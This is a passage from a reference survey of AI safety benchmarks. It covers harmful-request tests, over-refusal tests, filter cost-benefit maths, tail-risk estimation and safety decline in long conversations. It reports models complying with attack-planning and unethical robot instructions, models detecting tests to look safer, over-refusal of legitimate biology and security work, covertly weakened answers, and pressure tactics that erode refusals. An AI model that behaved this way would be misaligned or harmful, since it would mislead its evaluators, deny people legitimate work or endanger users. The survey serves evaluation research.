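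Results were worse in a separate test of ten consumer chatbots by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group asked the chatbots for help planning violent attacks and included clues to the user's motives, such as racist remarks. According to the security association ASIS, eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in all of its responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Anthropic's Claude actively discouraged the user in 76%. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem, and that Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models.

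### Comparisons across more models

Claude and the open-weight model Falcon3 ranked safest in the terrorism pilot. Tech Against Terrorism concluded that being open or closed was not what separated safer models from less safe ones, but the pilot tested only four closed models, too few to establish this. Nakao and Takemoto tested 26 closed models and 46 open-weight ones and found a large gap between the two groups.

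The test put each model in charge of a simulated hospital robot and gave it a list of the robot's skills and a description of a patient's room. The model then received 270 harmful instructions, one at a time, covering nine kinds of misconduct, such as ignoring an emergency alarm, giving one patient another's medicine and stealing controlled drugs. A grader judged the model's words and planned actions against the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. A response counted as a violation if the grader named at least one principle it breached.

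On average, the models violated the principles in 54.4% of cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 6.3% to 98.1%. The median was 23.7% for closed models and 72.8% for open-weight ones. Claude models averaged 13.5%, Gemini models 28.0%, GPT models 36.9% and Llama models 80.7%. The models refused overtly destructive instructions more often than plausible ones, such as changing the settings on a medical device.

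Size and age explain some of the gap between open and closed models. The open-weight group included models with fewer than a billion parameters, and its larger and newer models did better. The worst closed model was the old GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a violation rate of 93.3%. Specialised medical training didn't reliably help, since only seven of the 14 medical models that Nakao and Takemoto compared with their general-purpose counterparts had a lower violation rate. Reminding the 17 worst models to behave responsibly lowered their average violation rate only from 90.1% to 84.6%.

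Two weaknesses in the test could affect these rates. Some instructions are ambiguous, such as one telling the robot to immediately increase the oxygen supply from a life-support machine, which a doctor might order. The test also relied on OpenAI's models at every stage. GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it wrote the instructions, GPT-5 confirmed that they were unethical, and GPT-5.4 graded the responses, including those of other OpenAI models. Any errors of judgment that these models share probably affect the test as well.

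Contreras compared 20 commercially available models in July 2025 and gave them average safety scores between 52.4% and 86.2%. The models did best on misinformation, with an average of 95.7%, and worst on privacy and impersonation, with 24.3%. Much of this difference may come from the policies and prompts. The sample misinformation prompts ask whether familiar false claims are true, such as that vaccines cause autism, and a model can pass by answering correctly. The privacy policy forbids any content falsely attributed to a real person, which seems to rule out a parody of a politician's speech, so a model could lose points for following its own developer's rules. Contreras's company sells the tool, so it benefits from a finding that existing models need more testing.

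### The industry standard and the tests it followed

AILuminate is meant to give buyers and regulators a common standard. It simulates a user with harmful intentions and little or moderate knowledge, and it covers only single questions. The English grades in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* include "Very Good" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and "Good" for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Those models date from 2024 and are now several generations old. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" under standard use, but every tested model did worse when prompts included jailbreak attempts.

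MLCommons's grades are easy to misread because they are relative to a reference system, which is built from two of the best-performing open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A system earns "Good" if it produces between half and one and a half times as many violating responses as the reference, and "Poor" if it produces more than three times as many. If the reference system violated the rules on 2% of prompts, a model with the same rate would get "Good". If MLCommons later adopted a reference with a rate of 0.5%, the same model would get "Poor".

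AILuminate can fail a response simply for giving medical, legal or financial advice without a disclaimer. This makes it a weak measure of harmful advice, because a wrong dose with a disclaimer might pass, and a correct dose without one could fail. Providers can also keep their systems out of the published results, and the French report omits one system each from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA for this reason. MLCommons itself warns that a good result means only that the test found no critical weakness, not that the model is safe.

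HarmBench, StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench are older tests, all from 2024. Developers at the time reported results on different benchmarks, which made their models hard to compare. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate the leading models. To address this, it evaluates 24 models on the same five tests, including HarmBench. Stanford AIMS now marks HarmBench as saturated, meaning that models score too near the top for the results to separate them well. Researchers still use it to compare results with older work.

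No single test has replaced these three. AILuminate has broad coverage, and FORTRESS provides detailed grading by subject. On 1 December 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that combines versions of FORTRESS and three other public benchmarks with the company's own test of resistance to common attacks (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). The score also rewards answering harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first. The index deliberately excludes subjects where the right response is a matter of judgment, such as bias and manipulation. This makes the grading more reliable but leaves out many of the disputes about unethical output.

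Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their providers' services and runs open-weight models locally without safety filters. These are the conditions a motivated user would face, but they mean that a closed model's score may depend on its provider's filters as well as its training.

Gray Swan, a startup, writes its own benchmarks for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and keeps the prompts private. The tracker reports how often a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. For chemical weapons, the rate was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. These rates are far lower than those in the terrorism pilot, even though Gray Swan's prompts are designed to defeat safeguards. The newest closed models seem to resist well on the subjects their developers guard most closely, but these results don't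 show how they would respond to requests about edged weapons or avoiding detection.

### Prompts that announce their purpose

Critics object that benchmark prompts are unrealistically blunt, since a fraudster has no reason to mention fraud. A model could learn to refuse alarming words and still help anyone who leaves them out. The terrorism pilot and the hospital test both support this objection. In the pilot, compliance more than doubled when the stated reason changed to research. In the hospital test, compliance was also higher when the harmful instructions were more plausible.

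Test designers have a reasonable defence for using blunt prompts. MLCommons says it wrote its prompts to be clear-cut and easy to assess. When a prompt could plausibly come from an honest user, a helpful response is no longer clearly a failure, and graders will disagree about it. Blunt prompts therefore measure only whether a model refuses when the harm is obvious, but they do so fairly reliably. A model that fails such a test has a serious problem, but passing does not rule out the problem the critics describe. Asking for the same content with several stated reasons, as the pilot did, partly avoids the grading difficulty because comparing the responses shows how much the model relies on the user's word.

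### Scores that track general capability

Another criticism is that safety scores may rise simply because models are getting more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' results on safety benchmarks with a combined score for general ability and with the computing power used to train them. Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general ability. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

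The criticism applies to some kinds of test more than others. The correlation with capability was high for truthfulness and for resistance to a fixed set of attacks, and relatively low for resistance to attacks that adapt to the model. It was negative for measures of weapons risk, so more capable models tended to look less safe. Results from *FORTRESS* also show that capability alone doesn't determine a model's risk score. On a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is better, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14 and the newer, more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66. Claude also refused far more harmless requests, which the risk score doesn't measure.

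The hospital test is harder to interpret. Among open-weight models, the violation rate was 10.5 points lower for each standard deviation increase in size (on a logarithmic scale) and 13 points lower for each standard deviation increase in release date. Better alignment training or better understanding of the instructions could explain this, and the data can't separate the two. The cause may not matter much to someone choosing a model, because a model that refuses more reliably is safer to deploy either way, but it matters for judging whether alignment research is working.

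Averaging several benchmarks doesn't solve this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave eight safety benchmarks to 192 models and analysed the results with item response theory, a statistical method developed for human exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each prompt a difficulty b, and estimates the probability of a safe response as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b)))

where a measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. A single underlying ability explained only 47% of the variation between models. Three abilities explained 77%, and the researchers named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench measured nearly the same thing, with a correlation of 0.89, so including both in an average counts refusal strictness twice. A model could raise such an average by refusing more of everything.

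### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. The *AI safety* page of the news digest AIAIAI.FYI carries a report that OpenAI says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. If so, benchmark scores may understate how often those models comply with harmful requests in ordinary use.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated the problem by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When this instruction applied to every prompt, it raised the models' estimated ability by a median of 1.69 on the θ scale. For a typical prompt with a = 1, that raises a 50% chance of refusal to 84%. The researchers then tried to detect the change without knowing which runs included the instruction. When a model became cautious only on certain prompts, it often produced an improbable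 pattern of answers, failing easy prompts while passing harder ones. If it became cautious on every prompt, the pattern looked normal, but its estimated ability no longer matched earlier measurements. Together the two checks caught 94–97% of the altered runs, with the first check set to wrongly flag 10% of genuine models.

This is encouraging for auditors who have earlier results to compare, but the models were following an instruction, not trying to avoid detection. The researchers acknowledge that a model trained to evade such checks might pass them. Recognising a test may matter less for the bluntest prompts, since a model that refuses an openly murderous request during an evaluation will probably refuse it in ordinary use. The risk is greater with realistic prompts, where the model's caution could come from small signs that the prompt is artificial.

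## Tests for refusing too much

A program that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test made only of harmful ones, so Artificial Analysis's Safety Index includes harmless requests too. Researchers have also built separate tests for over-refusal, mostly from harmless requests that look harmful.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

*XSTest* (2023) was the first benchmark for excessive refusal. It has 250 safe prompts, including a question about Harry Potter's criminal history, and matches them with unsafe prompts of similar structure. To do well, a model has to answer the safe prompts and refuse the unsafe ones. *XSTest* attributed most failures to "lexical overfitting", in which models reacted to alarming words instead of to the request. One version of Llama 2 declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, on the grounds that the question was not meaningful.

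*OR-Bench* (2024) generated 80,000 such prompts automatically. Among the 32 models tested, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found no such link among 21 open-weight models (correlation −0.03). On the *OR-Bench* prompts, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did better on both counts, with 0.8% and 0.16%. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of the harmless requests but complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones.

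I don't think this disproves the trade-off. A poorly trained model can be bad at both tasks, and a few such models in a sample will hide a trade-off that each developer still faces when adjusting its own model. But this does show that a high refusal rate is no evidence of safety. Most of the models were small and old, and the two graders often disagreed about what counted as harmful compliance, though they agreed closely about over-refusal.

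### Biology requests in 2026

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on requests from protein-design research. It has 47 tasks, each in three versions that differ mainly in the protein involved. The benign version uses an ordinary human protein, the borderline version uses one from a dangerous microbe such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. It also includes 15 openly harmful requests that every model should refuse. The table gives the refusal rates for seven of the models.

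| Model | Benign | Dual-use | Openly harmful | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.00 |

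The last column is Youden's J, the dual-use refusal rate minus the benign one. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate of all 19 models, but it refused the dual-use and benign versions at almost the same rate.

J relies on the assumption that the dual-use requests should be refused, and I doubt that many of them should. One asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which is how an antidote might work. Replacing the dual-use requests with the openly harmful ones raises Gemini's score from 0.13 to 0.92, close to Grok's 0.97, but leaves Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.23. Opus 4.7 scored worse than Opus 4.5 on both measures because it refused more than twice as many benign requests and could not improve on the older model's refusal of every dangerous one.

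Almost all of the Claude refusals (99.8%) cited safety policy, which suggests that they came more from a filter around the model than from the model's own case-by-case judgment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, supports this interpretation. When Anthropic tested the model through its programming interface without the production filters, the model refused none of the harmless prompts on sensitive subjects.

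How often customers trigger the filters depends on their work. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, flagged requests went to a less capable model, Opus 4.8, which the company calls a fallback. Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, and the testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that an update had cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

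### What a 1% error rate costs

Filters stop many legitimate requests mainly because malicious ones are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are malicious, and a filter catches 99% of those but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It stops about 10 malicious requests and about 100 legitimate ones, so about ten of every eleven requests it blocks are legitimate.

That may still be a good bargain. Call the malicious share p, the fraction of malicious requests caught t, and the fraction of legitimate requests wrongly blocked f. If stopping a malicious request prevents harm H, and a wrongful block costs C, the filter does more good than harm when

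p × t × H > (1 − p) × f × C

The next table keeps the same filter and sets C at an invented $5 of wasted time.

| Malicious share | Malicious requests stopped per million | Legitimate requests blocked per million | Filter pays if H exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | $5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | $50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | $505 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 10,000 | $505,000 |

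In the invented fraud example from the start of this reference, 1 request in 10,000 was malicious and complying with a malicious request caused an average of $60 in harm, so the filter would cost more than it saved. In the weapons example, only 1 request in 10 million was malicious, but complying with one caused $10 million in expected damage, so the filter would be worth having even though it blocked 100,000 legitimate requests for each malicious one.

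That result assumes the filter is the only safeguard. If the model already refused 99% of the weapons requests, the filter would prevent an average of only $100,000 in harm per malicious request, and its benefits would no longer exceed its costs. A second safeguard is worth much less when the first one works, unless it targets the requests the first one misses.

Developers can improve the balance by checking in stages. Anthropic screens all traffic with a probe of the model's internal activity, which takes little compute, and sends whatever looks related to cybersecurity to a separate classifier. Suppose a probe like this sent the classifier 99% of malicious requests and 5% of harmless ones. Out of the example's 10,000 requests, the classifier would see about 10 malicious requests and 500 harmless ones. With the same 1% error rate, it would wrongly block about five harmless requests instead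 of 100, provided the two stages erred independently.

Published accuracy figures seldom give both error rates. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that it blocked one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases, but this figure doesn't measure the share of all malicious requests it catches. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026) noted that the classifier might also block harmless requests more often. Anthropic's June figure, a 5% ceiling on the share of sessions that trigger the safeguards, is more informative. If 5% of sessions triggered them and 1 in 1,000 was malicious, at least 98% of the interrupted sessions had no malicious user.

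The system card for Fable 5.1 provides figures for a similar calculation about the model's own refusals. On Anthropic's consumer site, the model receives standing safety instructions before the user's message. With these instructions, it responded harmlessly to 99.53% of harmful requests, compared with 94.67% through the API without them. It also refused 0.34% of harmless requests, compared with none through the API. At these rates, if 10 of 10,000 requests were malicious, the instructions would prevent about 0.5 harmful responses on average and cause 34 wrongful refusals. The actual number of wrongful refusals would be lower, because Anthropic tested harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, which most real requests don't involve.

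### Limiting the answer instead of refusing the topic

A refusal rule makes a model either answer a request in full or not answer at all. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, described OpenAI's alternative. They asked OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical details about igniting a firework material in two slightly different wordings. The model answered the neutral wording in full and refused the more suspicious one outright, although the danger lay in the content of the answer, which was the same for both.

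Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. Developers first train the model on examples in which it reasons about the written policy and then does one of three things: answers fully, gives only general guidance, or declines with an explanation and safer alternatives. Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

r = h × s

where h scores helpfulness and s scores safety, both from 0 to 1. A dangerous answer has s = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but might have h = 0.1 and earn 0.1, while a safe overview with h = 0.6 would earn 0.6. Adding the two scores, as in the earlier example of conflicting rewards, would let a very helpful answer make up for being dangerous. Multiplying them prevents this at the extreme but not in the middle. A complete answer that the grader considers slightly unsafe, with h = 1 and s = 0.7, still beats the safe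 overview.

OpenAI changed its policy to match. For example, the model may now describe common methods of car theft in broad terms, but not give detailed help. It should still refuse if the user states a harmful purpose.

Yuan and colleagues tested two versions of a model on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The versions differed only in whether their safety training used refusals or safe completions. The safe-completion version was safer on requests with unclear intent and about equally safe on the others. Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy rated 90% of its responses to a sample of prompts about illicit behaviour as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version. The reviewers found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

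The gain in safety is modest, and part of the gain in helpfulness comes from the scoring. The automated grader gave a bare refusal the lowest mark and gave credit for alternatives, so a model that refused more politely would score better even if the user learned nothing new. The strongest result is that GPT-5's unsafe responses were less severe than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, against 42.7% for o3. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

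Reviewers still rated a tenth of the safe-completion responses unsafe, and the controlled comparison found a small increase in unsafe responses to openly malicious requests about illicit acts. Partial answers are also harder to grade than refusals. In *RefusalBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave partial help on 64.3% of dual-use requests, but the label doesn't distinguish answers that left out the dangerous part from those that only added a warning. Anthropic found a similar problem in Fable 5.1, which declined to name a drug dose for injection and then gave specific details about injecting more safely. Anthropic deliberately graded strictly and counted many such answers as failures.

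*ALTSTEER* (2026) makes refusals more useful by adding explanations and constructive alternatives, without changing which requests the model refuses.

### Who gets refused

Measured over-refusal is highest in biology. In *RefusalBench*, Claude models refused 83.6% of enzyme-design tasks and 10.1% of structure-prediction tasks, even though all the tasks involved harmless human proteins. Refusals are especially disruptive when a model is running a series of steps, because one refusal can stop the whole job. If the chance of refusal were 3% at each of 20 steps, and the refusals were independent, nearly half of all jobs would fail.

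Anthropic's August update was meant to help people interpreting lab results, asking about symptoms, studying biology or doing clinical work, which suggests that the earlier filter had been catching their requests. Virologists and toxicologists gained less because dual-use work in their fields remained barred (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

Much of the evidence from security researchers is anecdotal. PiunikaWeb (2026) described researchers who had to restart a session because something earlier in the conversation had triggered a block. A writer at AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked while using Claude Code to analyse a worm that targeted it. Anthropic measured the problem on real coding traffic and found that Fable 5.1 blocked much less defensive work than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. The company chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because that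 model was better at cyberattacks. The blocks also hurt Anthropic. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

Models can also refuse people looking for help or ordinary conversation. Llama-3-8B refused to answer someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, and Al Hasan and Biswas found that a later version refused 16.3% of harmless prompts mentioning Jewish people. The newest closed models seem to refuse harmless requests about sensitive subjects much less often, at least without their filters. On Anthropic's consumer site, Fable 5.1 refused 0.45% of harmless requests about suicide and self-harm.

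A benchmark that counts refusals can miss restrictions that users aren't told about, because it would record the weakened answers as normal help. Willison (2026) described one such restriction, an Anthropic policy of limiting Fable 5's effectiveness on requests to develop advanced language models. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible.

### Fewer restrictions for verified users

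A model usually can't check whether someone who claims to be a researcher is one, but a provider can. In February 2026, OpenAI launched a scheme under which its models refuse approved security workers less often (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). OpenAI now offers two levels, Blue and Red. Anthropic has programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. The cybersecurity programme has three tiers. The lowest covers work such as malware analysis and incident response, and the next covers authorised attacks on a client's systems.

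Verifying users changes the share of requests that are malicious. If that share fell from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the filter in the example would be worth using only if each malicious request it stopped prevented at least about $5,000 in harm, up from $50. This higher threshold justifies looser rules for most tasks, but not for the most dangerous ones. Anthropic accordingly did not let users apply through its scheme's ordinary process for an exemption from its block on developing ransomware, which has almost no defensive use. OpenAI also warns that approved users may still have some requests refused.

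The schemes reduce refusals for approved users but add paperwork and take away some privacy. Applicants to Anthropic's programme have to verify their identity and describe their work. OpenAI doesn't automatically exempt approved users from data retention, so people who handle a client's secrets may be unable to use its scheme. OpenAI can also withdraw an individual's approval if they turn off advanced account security or have no qualifying hardware key. This is inconvenient but sensible, since a stolen account with fewer restrictions would be valuable to an attacker. Independent researchers have fewer options than companies, because Anthropic lets individuals apply only for the lowest tier.

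## Rare outputs and long conversations

Most of the benchmarks described so far send a model one request and grade the reply. They can miss very rare failures and those that appear only late in a conversation. Both kinds matter because people send language models billions of requests a day.

### What a perfect score rules out

If a model's true failure rate is p and trials are independent, the chance that it passes all n trials of a test is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a perfect score, the highest plausible failure rate, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

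A thousand trials without a harmful response show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. A model that fails once in 100,000 responses has a 99% chance of passing all thousand trials, yet it would produce about 10,000 harmful responses in a billion requests. A tester would need about 300,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The figure of 10,000 is right only if the failure rate applies to every request. If it applies only to harmful requests, and 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a billion requests would produce about one harmful response. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies the failure rate by the number of requests, and assumes that responses are independent. The multiplication gives the right average even if they aren't, as long as the failure rate was measured on requests like those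 users actually send.

How many trials are enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who starts with even odds that a model is unsafe and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one. The regulator would need 915 trials without a failure if an unsafe model's harm rate were 1%, and 92,097 if it were 0.01%. These numbers are about three times what the rule of three gives. One reason is the higher standard of proof. Another seems to be that an acceptable model is also assumed to fail sometimes, at half the unsafe model's rate.

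Published results don't always give a usable n, the number of independent trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited zero and near-zero results that developers had reported. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, and one from Anthropic counted tasks with 30 attempts at each. Neither count can simply be used as n, because attempts at the same task are not independent. A hundred refusals of one request are little evidence that a model will refuse a different one. A "0%" reported without the number of trials could even be 0.4%, rounded down.

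The upper bound also depends on how many harmful responses the grader notices. If the grader notices only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises people who read that a drug caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it.

### Estimating very low failure rates

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first measured rare failures by direct sampling, which takes a lot of compute. They sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without jailbreaks, to five small open-weight models and collected 10,000 responses to each request from each model. The models chose their words partly at random, as they do in ordinary use. StrongREJECT's grader scored the responses from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a score of 0.75 or more as harmful. The table compares the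 results with those of a test that takes one response per request at temperature zero.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response, single test | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling was certain to find more harmful responses, since alignment training never reduces their probability to zero. But it also revealed a ten-point difference between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which had the same score on the single test.

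False alarms by the grader could inflate the last column. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless responses, even a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of requests. Olmo appeared to fail on only 17.9%, so false alarms were probably much rarer, unless the grader's error rate varied a lot between models.

Collecting 10,000 responses to every request is too expensive for routine testing. Angell and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events:

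1. They make a less safe copy of the model by altering its internal activity, so that harmful responses become common enough to study.
2. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the version of the copy that should give the most stable estimates. It has to produce harmful responses often while staying reasonably close to the original.
3. They sample responses from the copy, typically 500 or 1,000 per request, and grade them.
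4. They weight each harmful response by how probable it was under the original model compared with the copy. Harmless responses count as zero.

The estimated failure rate for a request is the average over all k samples:

estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if response xᵢ is harmful and 0 if it isn't, p(xᵢ) is the response's probability under the original model, and q(xᵢ) is its probability under the copy. Suppose 100 of 500 responses are harmful, and the copy was 2,000 times as likely as the original to write each of them. The estimate is 100 / 2,000 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original would include no harmful responses 95% of the time.

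The estimates generally agreed with those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Finding a good copy takes some extra work, but the same copy works for all the requests. The researchers also estimated how often two of the models flattered the user or invented facts in response to leading but harmless questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and it helped most with flattery, which was rarer than invented facts.

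The more efficient method made it practical to study how wording affects risk. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests. Rewording one request about spreading xenophobia raised Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful response from about one in a million to 19%. Direct sampling supported the general pattern. In a subset of 100 requests, with 100 samples each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the riskiest rewordings. A very low rate for one wording of a request is therefore poor evidence about the rate for other wordings.

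A developer can still use many such estimates to predict the worst case. If 1 request in 1,000 carries a risk above 10%, a set of 5,000 requests has a 99% chance of including at least one such request. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest risks among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But both groups came from the same benchmark, so the predictions might be worse for unfamiliar kinds of request.

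The method can also fail without obvious signs. If the original model sometimes gives a kind of harmful response that the copy almost never writes, the samples will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. If the copy differs too much from the original, a few responses with enormous weights can dominate the average. The researchers compared the two methods only on requests where direct sampling had found some harm, so their smallest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion, remain unchecked. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, so a developer can use it on a closed model but an outside tester normally can't. The experiments didn't cover reasoning models or conversations of more than one turn.

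### A user who keeps asking

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested what happens when a user doesn't accept a refusal. They gave three open-weight models two opening requests, one for specialised medical advice, such as medication doses, and one for information about building a weapon. A second copy of each model played the user and kept pursuing the original request. Llama Guard 4, an automated safety classifier, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

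In the shorter test, the assistant wrote two alternative replies at each turn and the simulated user wrote two follow-ups to each, until the conversation had branched into 2,048 paths. The researchers repeated this ten times for each combination of model and request. In the longer test, they followed 2,500 unbranched conversations per combination. Each ran to the assistant's 51st reply, which the paper calls depth 101 because it counts messages from both sides.

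| Model and request | Safe at first reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapon | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapon | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapon | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Much of the decline came within the first six replies, and it continued without the simulated user having to become more openly harmful. After 30 to 40 messages, the classifier rated about half or more of the user's messages safe, but the assistant's replies were still getting worse. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the assistant's earlier concessions stay in the conversation and make further ones more likely. They also caution that a user can pursue the original goal with messages that look harmless. A user who writes "Go on", for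 example, may be requesting more harmful content.

The conversations also continued after the first unsafe reply, so the later figures partly reflect follow-up questions about help the model had already given. These figures don't show how many conversations stayed safe throughout, which would be more useful. As with AILuminate, the medical results may also include some correct doses that were marked unsafe.

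The longer test produced 15,000 conversations, but they all began with one of two requests. This repetition gives a precise measure of how the models handle those two requests, and a quirk of one model is unlikely to explain the decline, which was similar in all three. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that the test can't show how common the decline is across harmful requests in general. They also don't claim that length alone caused it, since the number of turns, the user's pressure and the model's own earlier replies increased together.

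### Long conversations without hostile intent

Many people have long conversations with chatbots without trying to get anything forbidden. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real chat logs from 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, connected with their chatbot use. It replayed parts of these conversations to newer models and graded their next replies. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the replay included 350 additional earlier messages.

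They also tried to separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of the chatbot's earlier behaviour. For GPT-5.4, after accounting for how often the chatbot had already behaved in the same way, 100 more messages raised the rate of delusional responses by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 points. The extra messages had no clear effect on flattery or on actively helping with harm.

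The researchers chose harmful conversations, so these rates don't describe ordinary chats. The automated grader agreed with human labels only 78% of the time. The replay also used another chatbot's replies, which the tested model might never have written.

Longer conversations make some models less safe and others more protective. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the same 116-turn conversation with a fictional user who came to believe that reality was a simulation. With more of this history, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to respond less safely, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split using a 30-message script. Claude Opus 4.5 began treating the user's experiences as a possible clinical problem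 on the fifth message, and four older models never did. A long history contains more warning signs as well as more pressure to agree, so a single-message test can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

The user's behavior matters as well as the number of turns. In *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), three models talked to simulated psychiatric patients. The models first overstepped a safety boundary after an average of 9.21 turns when the pressure followed a fixed progression, and after an average of 4.64 when the simulated patient adapted to the model's replies.

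OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. Since then, families have sued OpenAI over long conversations that ended in deaths.

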